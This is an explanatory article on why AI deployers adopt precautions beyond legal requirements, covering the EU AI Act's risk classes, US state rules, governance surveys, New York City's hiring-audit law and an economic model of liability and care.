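# Why AI deployers adopt safety standards stricter than any rule requires

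## What does it mean for an AI deployer to do more than the rules require?

Over-compliance in artificial intelligence (AI) means testing, restricting or monitoring an AI system more than any binding rule requires. The term does not imply that the extra precautions are excessive, or that they work. Firms have private reasons to take them, including the risk of lawsuits, insurance terms, the purchasing conditions of large customers, the reactions of consumers, investors and app stores, and rules that apply abroad or that managers expect at home.

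Suppose a clothing retailer in Spain licenses a chatbot from a software company to answer questions on its website about sizes, deliveries and refunds. The main statute is the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and was amended in July 2026. Under the current text (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), the retailer has few duties that concern the chatbot. It must avoid a short list of banned practices and take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. The Act leaves consumer protection and data protection law in place, so the retailer also owes its customers what it would owe them if a person answered the messages.

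The retailer could also take several steps that the AI Act doesn't specifically require for a chatbot of this kind. Before launch, its staff could spend two weeks trying to get the chatbot to make false refund promises or give abusive replies. They could limit it to orders and returns, pass distressed customers to a person, read a sample of conversations every week, and keep a switch that takes the system offline within minutes.

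The retailer in this example is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The software company is the *provider* because it developed the system, or had someone develop it, and put it on the market under its own name. If the retailer commissioned its own chatbot and ran it under its own brand, it would be both deployer and provider, and would take on the provider's duties.

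The *legal minimum* is the set of precautions that a binding rule specifically requires for a given system. This excludes general duties, such as the duty not to mislead consumers. A general duty leaves the retailer to work out how much testing is enough, and a judge may later disagree. It influences the retailer through the prospect of a lawsuit, so it belongs among the private pressures.

### How the AI Act sorts systems

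The European Commission's *AI Act* page shows a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. The upper two correspond to defined legal categories. "Limited risk" and "minimal risk" are informal labels that the Act doesn't define, and official usage varies. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, uses "transparency risks" where the Commission uses "limited risk". Below the high-risk class, the Act imposes a short set of disclosure duties in Article 50 and almost nothing else specific. Here, a *low-risk-classified system* is any system outside the high-risk class, with few or no specific safety duties, whatever harm it causes in use.

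Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans nine practices, by the Commission's count, including social scoring, untargeted scraping of facial images, and inferring employees' emotions at work. Two of the bans could apply to a chatbot. One covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply where the practice has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that gives a customer dangerously wrong advice without manipulating the customer or exploiting a vulnerability falls outside both bans, even if the advice causes harm.

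The newest ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amending regulation that introduced the ban, limit deployers' liability to using a system for the purpose of making such material. A deployer that generates it by accident does not breach the ban, even if the provider left out safeguards that it should have built in. A deployer can therefore run an image tool with poor filters and still comply with this ban, as long as it does not set out to make such material.

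An AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, which the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives in full. One covers a system that is a product, or the safety component of a product, under one of the EU product safety laws in Annex I of the AI Act, if that law requires an outside body to check the product before sale. *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note from the law firm Skadden, gives the Commission's examples from lifts. A system that monitors cable wear and shuts down the lift when the wear becomes unsafe is a safety component. So is one that controls how fast the doors close, because a malfunction could injure someone. A system that only optimises the order in which the lift visits floors is not a safety component.

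The other way an AI system can qualify as high-risk is through a use listed in Annex III. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the list's eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Only certain uses within each area count. Simon and colleagues report that software that scores job applicants' CVs is high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final choice, while software that allocates office space or lunch times is not. Assessing whether someone can have a mortgage also counts, but assessing them for a premium credit card does not, since the Commission does not regard such a card as an essential service.

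Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from high-risk classification only if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights and does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work that a human has already completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or does preparatory work for an assessment. ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives document classification as an example. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning one that automatically processes personal data to evaluate them. A tool that files job applications by date of arrival might therefore be exempt, but one that ranks the applicants would not. A provider who relies on the exemption must write down the reasoning before the system goes on sale and give it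 to the authorities on request.

Article 50 divides transparency duties between providers and deployers. Providers must make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Deployers must tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them, and must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. For the Spanish retailer, the notice that opens each chat is therefore the software company's legal responsibility. The retailer itself would have to make a disclosure if its marketing team published a realistic AI-made video of a famous actor in one of its coats.

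These duties began on 2 August 2026. The Commission published guidance on them only thirteen days earlier, on 20 July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*). Legislators delayed only the duty to mark synthetic content, and only for systems already on the market, whose providers had until 2 December 2026. The delay did not extend to the chatbot notice, according to the Slovenian regulator (AKOS, 2026, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*).

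### The provider's stated purpose decides the class

Classification depends on what the Act calls a system's *intended purpose*, meaning the use the provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider makes the assessment itself, under the supervision of national authorities. Under Article 6, classification does not depend on whether the system has harmed anyone. A CV-ranking tool is high-risk before it has ranked any applicants. A shop's chatbot that has told several customers to mix bleach with an acidic cleaner is not high-risk, because answering shoppers' questions is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, can also fall outside the high-risk class, even after a user has come to serious harm.

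When the Commission considers adding a use to the Act's Annex III under Article 7, it must take into account the harm that such systems have already caused. But it can add uses only within the eight existing areas, so adding a harmful use outside them requires new legislation.

A provider cannot keep an AI system out of the high-risk class just by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, a system marketed for almost any purpose counts as high-risk despite such an exclusion if its examples and product positioning promote high-risk uses. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that many providers of general-purpose AI do advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Another law firm, Gowling WLG (2026),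 reads the draft as treating interconnected systems as one, so splitting a system into modules does not avoid the classification either.

Deployers can also change a system's class by changing its use. If the retailer uses the licensed customer service chatbot to rank job applicants, the system becomes high-risk and the retailer takes on the provider's obligations. A deployer also takes on those obligations if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

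The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for issuing them. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (2026) reports that more than 110 EU-based businesses were among those who lobbied for a two-year pause in enforcement. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a software vendor's guide, gives the end of 2026 as the Commission's target for the final text, and no report of its adoption had appeared by early December.

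The businesses got most of the pause they wanted. The Digital Omnibus delayed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Its recitals give late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as the reasons. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, only in October 2026.

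Once the duties apply, a deployer of CV-ranking software must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. Because of the delay, an employer that does all this in December 2026 exceeds the legal minimum, but the same practices will be mandatory by January 2028. Under the Act, systems already on the market before a cut-off date stay exempt until their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities have a separate deadline.

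### The invitation in Article 95

For systems outside the high-risk class, the Act relies on encouragement. Under the first paragraph of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 95*, the Commission's AI Office and the member states must promote codes of conduct through which firms voluntarily apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to these systems. Those requirements cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. The second paragraph, unlike the first, names deployers, in connection with codes for all AI systems on matters such as AI literacy, environmental impact and the effect on vulnerable people. The third allows any deployer to draw up its own code.

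The Spanish retailer could therefore write a code under which it treats its chatbot as if it were high-risk, but it could carry out only part of that code, because many of the requirements concern the system's design, which the software company controls. The retailer can keep the conversation logs and appoint someone to oversee the chatbot, but it usually cannot inspect the training data. The Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems, such as monitoring, are in a different section from the one that the first paragraph of Article 95 refers to, so a deployer that wanted to adopt the duties it can most easily carry out would have to go beyond that paragraph. Article 95 also doesn't reward firms for joining a code or penalize them for ignoring one, so its effect depends on how many firms adopt codes for their own reasons.

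### The position in the United States

The United States has no general federal statute comparable to the AI Act, so a retailer there starts from a lower and less uniform minimum. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive commercial practices, including false statements about refunds by a chatbot or a shop assistant, but it does not require the retailer to test or monitor the chatbot. Specific duties come mostly from the states, and they are narrow. Since 2019, California has barred firms from using a bot to mislead people online about its artificial identity in order to sell them something. Since 2024, Utah has required many businesses to disclose their use of generative AI when a customer asks. Because these specific requirements are so limited, much ordinary care by an American deployer already counts as over-compliance.

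### Three kinds of over-compliance

Doing more than the rules require can describe conduct of quite different value. Some precautions reduce harm. For example, if a retailer's staff find before launch that its chatbot invents a 90-day return period, and correct it, fewer customers lose money. You can tell that such a precaution works from how the system or the people around it behave.

Companies take other precautions because the rules are unclear. Suppose the retailer adds a feature that decides which shoppers may pay in instalments. The Commission's draft treats mortgages as high-risk and premium credit cards as not high-risk, and a shop's instalment plan falls somewhere between them. Gowling WLG warns that a business that over-classifies bears unnecessary cost and moves more slowly, while one that under-classifies risks fines, loss of market access and damage to its reputation. It cites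 fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, but that maximum applies to banned practices, and the maximum for high-risk breaches is 3%. Gowling WLG advises most businesses to build to the draft now, so a cautious retailer may treat the instalment feature as high-risk. Whether this is over-compliance depends on how a court eventually reads Annex III. The precaution may protect shoppers too, but the retailer took it to protect its legal position and has reason to drop the extra work if the rule is clarified in its favour.

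Some over-compliance is paperwork that changes little. The retailer could adopt a set of AI principles, appoint a committee and open a risk register while its chatbot kept inventing return periods. Documents can still be useful. Without a conversation log, for example, nobody would find the invented return period. A fair test is whether anyone would act differently if the document did not exist. Companies can also benefit under the classification rules from some activity that fails this test. Simon and colleagues advise companies to review their marketing and technical material so that it does not inadvertently bring a system into the high-risk class. Rewriting a brochure may be legally sensible and may even correct an error, but it does not change the software.

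Outsiders will often struggle to tell a hedge, a formality and a real safeguard apart, because a company can report any of them as "a risk assessment".

### The legal minimum, the firm's interest and society's interest

The level of precaution that the law requires, the level that is best for the firm and the level that is best for society are separate, and they can come in almost any order. Suppose that a monitoring tool for the retailer's chatbot costs €20,000 a year and prevents €50,000 of harm to customers, and that no rule requires it. If the retailer would otherwise bear €30,000 of that harm itself, through refunds, claims and lost sales, it has reason to buy the tool. If it would bear only €10,000, it would lose money by buying the tool, even though without it customers would suffer more harm than the tool costs. The legal minimum and society's interest are the same in both cases,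 and only the retailer's share of the harm differs.

The firm can also benefit from being more cautious than is good for its customers. The retailer might set its chatbot to refuse every question about latex, nickel or dyes in its clothes. No rule forbids this, and it lowers the risk of a claim over a wrong answer. But a customer with a nickel allergy who asks about the buttons on a pair of jeans would be better off with a chatbot that looked up the answer and passed the question to staff when unsure.

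## How many deployers go beyond the rules, and what do they do?

Most organisations that use AI report some precautions, but only a minority report controls that would catch a system going wrong in use. Between one in six and one in three, depending on the survey and its wording, claim good oversight of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. These figures don't measure over-compliance directly, because researchers ask managers which precautions they take, not which ones the law requires. For most systems, though, the law requires so little that nearly any testing or monitoring a firm reports goes beyond it.

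For *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), Deloitte surveyed 3,235 directors and senior executives involved in their companies' AI projects, in 24 countries, in August and September 2025. Of these, 21% reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. Deloitte gives no survey question beside this figure, so "mature" may have meant a working approval system to one respondent and a policy document to another. Only 23% of the companies were using agents at least moderately at the time, so many of those without a mature model had few agents to govern, but 74% expected to reach that level of use within two years.

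McKinsey, another consultancy, surveyed people responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Its *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) scored each organisation on a four-level scale from basic practices to a comprehensive programme. The average was 2.3, up from 2.0 a year earlier, and about a third reached level three or higher on controlling agents. Organisations with a specific function accountable for responsible AI averaged up to 2.6, compared with 1.8 for those without one. In nearly every category of risk, more respondents considered the risk relevant than were doing anything to reduce it.

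### Which precautions firms report

The closest thing to a measure of over-compliance is the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* (2025) by the research firm Fifth Quadrant, which matches specific practices to a voluntary government standard. In April and May 2025, the firm asked AI decision-makers at 418 Australian organisations with at least 20 staff which of 45 practices they had adopted. Organisations with 20 to 99 staff had adopted 13 on average, and those with 1,000 or more had adopted 16. The average index score was 43 out of 100, one point lower than in 2024. The score overstates current adoption, because a practice that an organisation only plans to adopt earns half the points of one it has adopted.

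Fifth Quadrant also asked the same people to rate their organisation's performance. The table compares the two sets of answers.

| Area | Report having the practice | Rate their performance 8 or more out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Human intervention in AI decisions | 37% | 58% |
| Ongoing monitoring | 33% | 56% |
| Regular testing and validation | 34% | 54% |
| Safety risk assessment | 33% | 51% |

More than a fifth of the organisations must therefore have rated themselves highly on monitoring without reporting a robust process for it.

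Before a firm can test or monitor its AI systems, it needs an inventory that lists every system in use, its purpose and the person responsible for it. One AI leader whom Deloitte interviewed discovered that the company had no clear list of the AI tools it was running, because teams had built them without central tracking. In a survey by the consultancy EY, two-thirds of organisations let staff who are not professional developers build AI tools, and half said they lacked visibility over what those staff were building.

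Other precautions limit what a system may do and make its actions traceable. Deloitte advises companies to define which decisions an agent may take alone and which need a person's approval, to monitor the agent in real time, and to keep a record of the full chain of its actions. A retailer might let an agent refund up to €50 unaided and send larger claims to staff, who could check the log to see why the agent had refunded a coat that was never returned. A former vice-president at a large telecommunications company told Deloitte that agents would at first mean more work for existing staff, who would have to watch them and step in at set points.

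The 45 practices in Fifth Quadrant's survey include no separate item for a switch that takes a system offline or for limiting the system's uses, so the survey can't show how common these measures are. Both are among the easiest for a deployer to adopt because neither requires access to the model.

For deployers that license their software, the most important practice is assessing the vendor's performance claims, but it was the least common in the survey. Only 21% of organisations had done this when they planned to use a model whose workings they couldn't see. The most common practice, reported by 49%, was keeping comprehensive documentation of how their AI was developed, including its data sources, model architecture and training. Some of these organisations build their own systems, but the technology they used most was generative AI, which is usually bought from a provider that doesn't disclose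 its training data. Some respondents were probably describing documents they had received, or answering loosely.

Later self-assessments suggest that committees are easier to set up than controls. Fifth Quadrant's *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports results from nearly 250 organisations that assessed themselves with an online version of the index. About 45% had a committee for AI risk or governance. Only 20% had robust processes to detect unintended consequences or a decline in a live system's performance, 21% offered recourse to members of the public whom a system had harmed, and 17% had oversight suited to autonomous systems. A third said they planned to add monitoring. A committee that receives no information about live systems is probably a formality, in the sense that people would act the same way without it.

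### Voluntary schemes

The European Commission invites companies to sign the AI Pact, a set of pledges to prepare early for the AI Act. More than 230 have signed since September 2024, according to the Commission's *AI Pact* page. They include the furniture retailer IKEA, the travel site Booking.com, the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo and the ferry operator Brittany Ferries, as well as many firms that sell AI systems or advice about them. In 2025, 20% of EU enterprises used AI, according to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from Estonia's standards body, EVS, so the signatories are far less than 1% of the firms that could join.

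Signing also commits a company to little. The core pledges are to adopt an AI governance strategy, identify systems likely to count as high-risk, and promote AI literacy among staff. The last of these overlaps with a duty the Act already imposes. More than half of the signatories added further pledges, on matters such as human oversight. None of the pledges is legally binding. The Commission invited signatories to report publicly on their progress after a year, but a company that had made no progress would face no penalty.

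The pact is not an Article 95 code, because its pledges cover duties already in the Act, many of which will bind signatories within two years. A company that has a strategy and has trained its staff can keep every core pledge without changing how it runs a chatbot classified as low-risk.

Uptake of ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation, is harder to establish. In the Australian survey, 36% said they had the ISO standard for AI management in place, which would be about 150 of the 418 organisations. That share is surprisingly high for a standard published in December 2023, and some of these organisations may not have been certified by an auditor. ISO's annual survey is the usual source for certificate counts. Global STD's summary of it, *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), lists 16 standards, including 96,709 certificates for information security (ISO/IEC 27001),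 but has no entry for ISO/IEC 42001.

Some early certificates belong to providers. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced one in November 2024 for four of its AI services and passed its first follow-up audit a year later. A shop that builds its chatbot on one of those services isn't certified as a result. Even if the shop had its own certificate, that wouldn't prove that the chatbot gives correct answers, since the standard concerns how an organisation manages AI.

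### A check from outside

Surveys depend on what managers choose to tell researchers. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, gave researchers public audits they could look for themselves. The law applies to software that scores or ranks people for hiring or promotion. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer using a covered tool must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary on its website and notify candidates. A covered employer that posts an audit is therefore only meeting the legal minimum. Still, what researchers found shows how far outsiders can confirm that a precaution exists.

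For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as job seekers would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer and also checking its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. After checking the students' findings and emailing the employers, the researchers counted 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York, only 14 had posted an audit. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weaker evidence about shops, warehouses and restaurants.

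The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, so the evidence doesn't show that about 95% of the employers were breaking it. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers using the same software can therefore have different duties if one gives the score more weight. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that decision.

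An employer without a posted audit might have no such tool, might have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or might never have heard of the law. It might also be waiting for an auditor, have posted the report on an obscure page, have sent the notice by email, or have kept its audit private. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this uncertainty, which lets outsiders count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere, which is a way of narrowing a system's use to avoid a rule.

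The law may not have required some of the 18 audits. One employer published a bias audit with a long disclaimer saying that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool. Wright and colleagues note that cautious firms may comply when a law's scope is unclear, that others comply for their reputation, and that auditors sell their services to firms that don't need them.

Employers also have a reason to hide an audit they have paid for. The audits report an *impact ratio*, the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no limit on the ratio, but someone suing an employer could use a low published ratio as evidence. All but nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues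 collected were above 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many hiring tools, perhaps most, had ratios below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Published audits probably give too favourable a picture of the tools in use, and firms do some testing that they never make public.

A longer search also found few audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, looked for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116, in 44 reports. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98% of these companies use software to track job applicants, though not all such software scores candidates. Many of the audits lacked demographic data for some applicants, which could conceal impact ratios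 below 0.8. In an audit of the property company Lendlease, examined by Wright and colleagues, the auditor did not report them for race or ethnicity.

### What official auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city had enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. Timko and Schmidt summarise it for DCI, a consultancy, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's consumer and worker protection department had looked at 32 companies with published audits and found little non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations, concerning the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the public posting. Because all these companies had published audits, the finding doesn't show how many employers that published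 nothing should have done so.

The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and it received very few. When the Comptroller's staff rang the city's helpline with test complaints, most of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. The low number of complaints is therefore poor evidence of compliance. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller's staff concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to set up a process for finding violations without complaints.

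Public bodies have similar trouble keeping track of their own systems. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that a separate state audit found the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. The city replied that its latest annual list contained a record number of tools. That could mean wider use, better reporting or both.

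### Why the surveys are weak evidence

Self-reported figures can be too high or too low. Managers may overrate their employers, as the gap between practices and ratings in the Australian survey suggests. Consultancies run many of the surveys and also sell advice on AI governance, so a finding that most companies are unprepared helps them win clients. Fifth Quadrant's 2025 index had a government sponsor, which removes one commercial motive, but it still relied on managers' answers. Outsiders' judgments may be no more accurate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, think their policyholders manage AI risk adequately.

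Surveys give no reliable measure of the harm that precautions prevent. About 8% of organisations in McKinsey's survey reported an AI-related incident, while 98% of the companies in EY's reported financial losses linked to AI risks, averaging about $4.2 million. The two surveys must be measuring different things, and neither compares the harm done by careful and careless firms. *The interplay between AI standards, regulations* (White, 2026) reports that Luis Aranda, an OECD economist, made a related point about technical standards at a 2026 conference, saying that they describe good practice but "don't tell you how to measure good".

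Counting incidents would not answer the question either, because a firm that checks more carefully finds more of them. If the Spanish retailer's staff read a sample of chats every week, they might record a dozen false refund promises in a year. A competitor with the same chatbot that never read its logs could truthfully report none.

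## When does it pay a firm to exceed the legal minimum?

Going beyond the rules pays if a firm expects to bear enough of the cost of harm itself, as the example of the retailer's monitoring tool showed. The fraction it expects to bear, the *internalised share*, is usually below 1 because some victims neither claim compensation nor take their custom elsewhere. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses a standard economic model of accidents in which a party weighs the cost of care against the expected cost of causing harm. Adding the internalised share to this model requires one more symbol, λ (lambda).

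### A worked example

Suppose a hardware chain in Ohio runs a chatbot that advises people on cleaners, paint strippers and power tools. A bad answer could injure someone. The chain spends x a year on care, such as testing, filters and staff who read the logs. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. An accident causes harm H of 2,000, and the probability of one in any year is

p(x) = 0.10 · e^(−x/50)

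With no precautions, the probability is 10%. Each additional 35 or so of spending halves it, so the first precautions improve safety far more than later ones.

Society bears the cost of precautions plus the expected harm, x + p(x)H, while the chain bears the same cost plus only its share of the expected harm, x + λp(x)H. Each total is lowest when one more unit of care saves exactly one unit of expected loss. An extra unit of care lowers the accident probability by a fiftieth of its current level, which saves society p(x) × 2,000 ÷ 50, or 40p(x). That saving equals 1 when the probability is 2.5%, which takes spending of 50 · ln 4, about 69. The chain saves only 40λp(x), so it stops at a higher probability, 2.5% divided by λ, after spending 50 · ln(4λ).

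If a rule requires precautions that cost 20 and reduce the probability to 6.7%, the chain spends 20 or the amount it would choose without the rule, whichever is larger.

| Internalised share (λ) | Spending on care | Accident probability | Care plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 (the legal minimum) | 6.7% | 154 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 135 |
| 1 | 69 | 2.5% | 119 |
| 1.5 | 90 | 1.7% | 123 |

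With a share of 0.5, the chain spends nearly three-quarters more than the rule requires, but still only half of what would be best for society. Its own costs, including its half of the expected harm, fall only from 87 at the legal minimum to about 85, while the total cost to everyone falls from 154 to 135. A manager who slightly underestimated the risk could decide that the extra testing wasn't worth it.

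Below a share of about 0.37, the chain only meets the legal minimum, because the care it would choose for itself costs less than 20. Below 0.25, it would take no care at all without a rule.

A firm's over-compliance is therefore a poor guide to how safe its system is. If legislators raised the minimum from 20 to 50, the chain with a share of 0.5 would meet the minimum but no longer exceed it, even though its accident probability would fall from 5% to 3.7%.

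A firm can also spend too much. With a share of 1.5, the chain spends 90, and the last 20 or so costs more than the harm it prevents. On this curve, total costs are only about 4 above the lowest possible level, compared with about 15 when the share is 0.5.

### What the share depends on

A firm pays damages only if the victim notices the harm, makes a claim and proves that the system caused the harm. Suppose 60% of the people the chatbot harms realise its advice was to blame, half of those sue, and two-thirds of those who sue win full compensation. The chain then expects to pay damages equal to about 20% of the harm (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.67). If damages were its only concern, it would do no more than the rule requires.

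Reputation can add to this. If each accident also drove away customers who would have brought in 600 of profit, the share would rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and the chain would spend 35 instead of 20. A customer who only suspects the chatbot can shop elsewhere, while winning a lawsuit takes more proof. But if nobody traces the harm to the chatbot, the chain loses neither lawsuits nor sales over it.

The share can exceed 1 because a firm can lose more than the harm it does. One reason is legal costs. *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) reports that for every dollar victims of product accidents receive through American courts, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on average in legal expenses. Another reason is public alarm. Audi's car sales in the United States fell by 69% after reports in the mid-1980s that its cars accelerated suddenly, though a government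 study later attributed the problem to the drivers.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm's assets limit the share of the harm it can pay for. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 in assets who causes $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if the harm had been $30,000. Economists call such a party *judgment-proof*, because a court cannot collect more than the party has.

Suppose the hardware chain is worth 400, counting its property and the value of its future business. It can't lose more than 400 of the 2,000, however many victims sue or customers leave, so its share is at most 0.2. Without the rule, it would spend nothing on care. The rule makes it spend 20, and the accident probability stays at 6.7%. With full liability and no lost sales, a chain would need assets of about 750 before it had any reason to exceed the rule.

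The incentive to exceed the legal minimum depends partly on the liability rule. Under *strict liability*, a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under *negligence* it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable. Shavell proves that negligence leads firms to take proper care at a lower level of assets, because a careful firm escapes liability entirely instead of only making it less likely. Suppose that a chain has assets of 740, every victim sues, and the court's standard is the efficient 69. Under strict liability the chain would spend about 20. Under negligence it can spend 69 and owe nothing, or spend 20 and run a 6.7% risk of losing everything, for an expected total cost of nearly 70, so meeting the standard is slightly cheaper. A chain with assets of 400 would still choose the legal minimum, since its expected cost there is only 47.

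The best evidence that this happens outside economists' models comes from oil and gas drilling in Texas. Drillers are supposed to plug wells that stop producing, to keep them from contaminating groundwater. Many drillers were small firms that could go bankrupt and leave the state to pay. In 2001, Texas began to require every driller to have a bond or similar guarantee, usually an insurer's promise to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the driller failed to clean up. Insurers charged more to drillers with weak finances or poor safety records, so drillers began to pay in advance for harm whose cost they could previously have left to the state.

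Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, on a date set by when it had first applied. Boomhower (2015), in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, could therefore compare producers that had to comply earlier with otherwise similar ones that had to comply later. About 6% of producers left the market immediately, nearly 70% more than would normally have left. Those that left were mostly small, and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average, while the largest 20% did not change theirs. Blowouts became less common, and fewer producers abandoned wells without plugging them.

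Boomhower (2019) concluded in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Violations of water protection rules fell noticeably among small drillers and hardly changed among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, *Risky business* (2019). The model predicts this contrast, since the large drillers already had enough to lose. But violations fell both because some drillers took more care and because some of the worst left the industry. The study is therefore better evidence that limited assets lead to harm than of how much more care a given firm takes once it has to pay.

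Drillers can also arrange to have little to lose. Boomhower lists several ways, including staying small, contracting out dangerous work to small firms, and dissolving the company before claims arrive. Recent work suggests that large firms do something similar by selling ageing wells. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, non-producing wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than wells that had not, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Wells that went to small firms were especially unlikely to be plugged. But large firms may also sell because small firms have lower running costs and can keep an old well going for longer. Wells sold to small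 firms were more likely to keep producing, so both motives may be at work.

An AI deployer could do the same by putting a risky chatbot in a subsidiary with few assets or leaving a small contractor to run it. The parent company's wealth then counts towards the share only if a court would let victims reach it.

### When nobody knows where courts will draw the line

Negligence law gives a firm a reason to meet the court's standard exactly, if it knows what the standard is. A company that runs a chatbot usually has to guess, because courts have had few chances to decide how much testing is reasonable.

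The hardware chain's options show how the guess affects spending. Suppose the chain can pay any judgment in full, and each victim sues unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Standard of care that a court might apply | Spending on care |
|---|---|
| 69 for certain | 69 |
| Anything from 49 to 89, all equally likely | 85 |
| Anything from 0 to 139, all equally likely | 64 |
| Anything from 0 to 139, with half of all claims failing for other reasons | 39 |

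The average standard is 69 in every row, yet modest uncertainty pushes the chain well above it and great uncertainty pushes it below.

Suppose the chain is spending 69 and considers spending 1 more. Expected harm is about 50, and the extra care reduces it by 1. The chain has an even chance of being made to pay for the harm, so this reduction is worth 0.5 to it. The extra care also lowers the chance that a court finds the chain negligent. If the possible standards run from 49 to 89, that chance falls by 1/40, which is worth 1.25 when the expected harm is 50. The chain gains 1.75 by spending 1, so it keeps increasing its spending. If the standards run from 0 to 139, the second gain shrinks to about 0.36 and the total to 0.86, so the chain cuts back.

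Calfee and Craswell (1985) derived these two opposing effects in general form in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a Federal Trade Commission working paper whose argument they published in a journal the following year. The first effect, known from the economics of crime, is that a party that may escape punishment takes less care. The second is that taking more care improves the odds of escaping punishment, which encourages more care. Which effect is stronger depends on how widely the possible standards are spread and how much a firm owes if it falls just short. Calfee and Craswell show that firms can take too much or too little care even if courts are equally likely to err in either direction.

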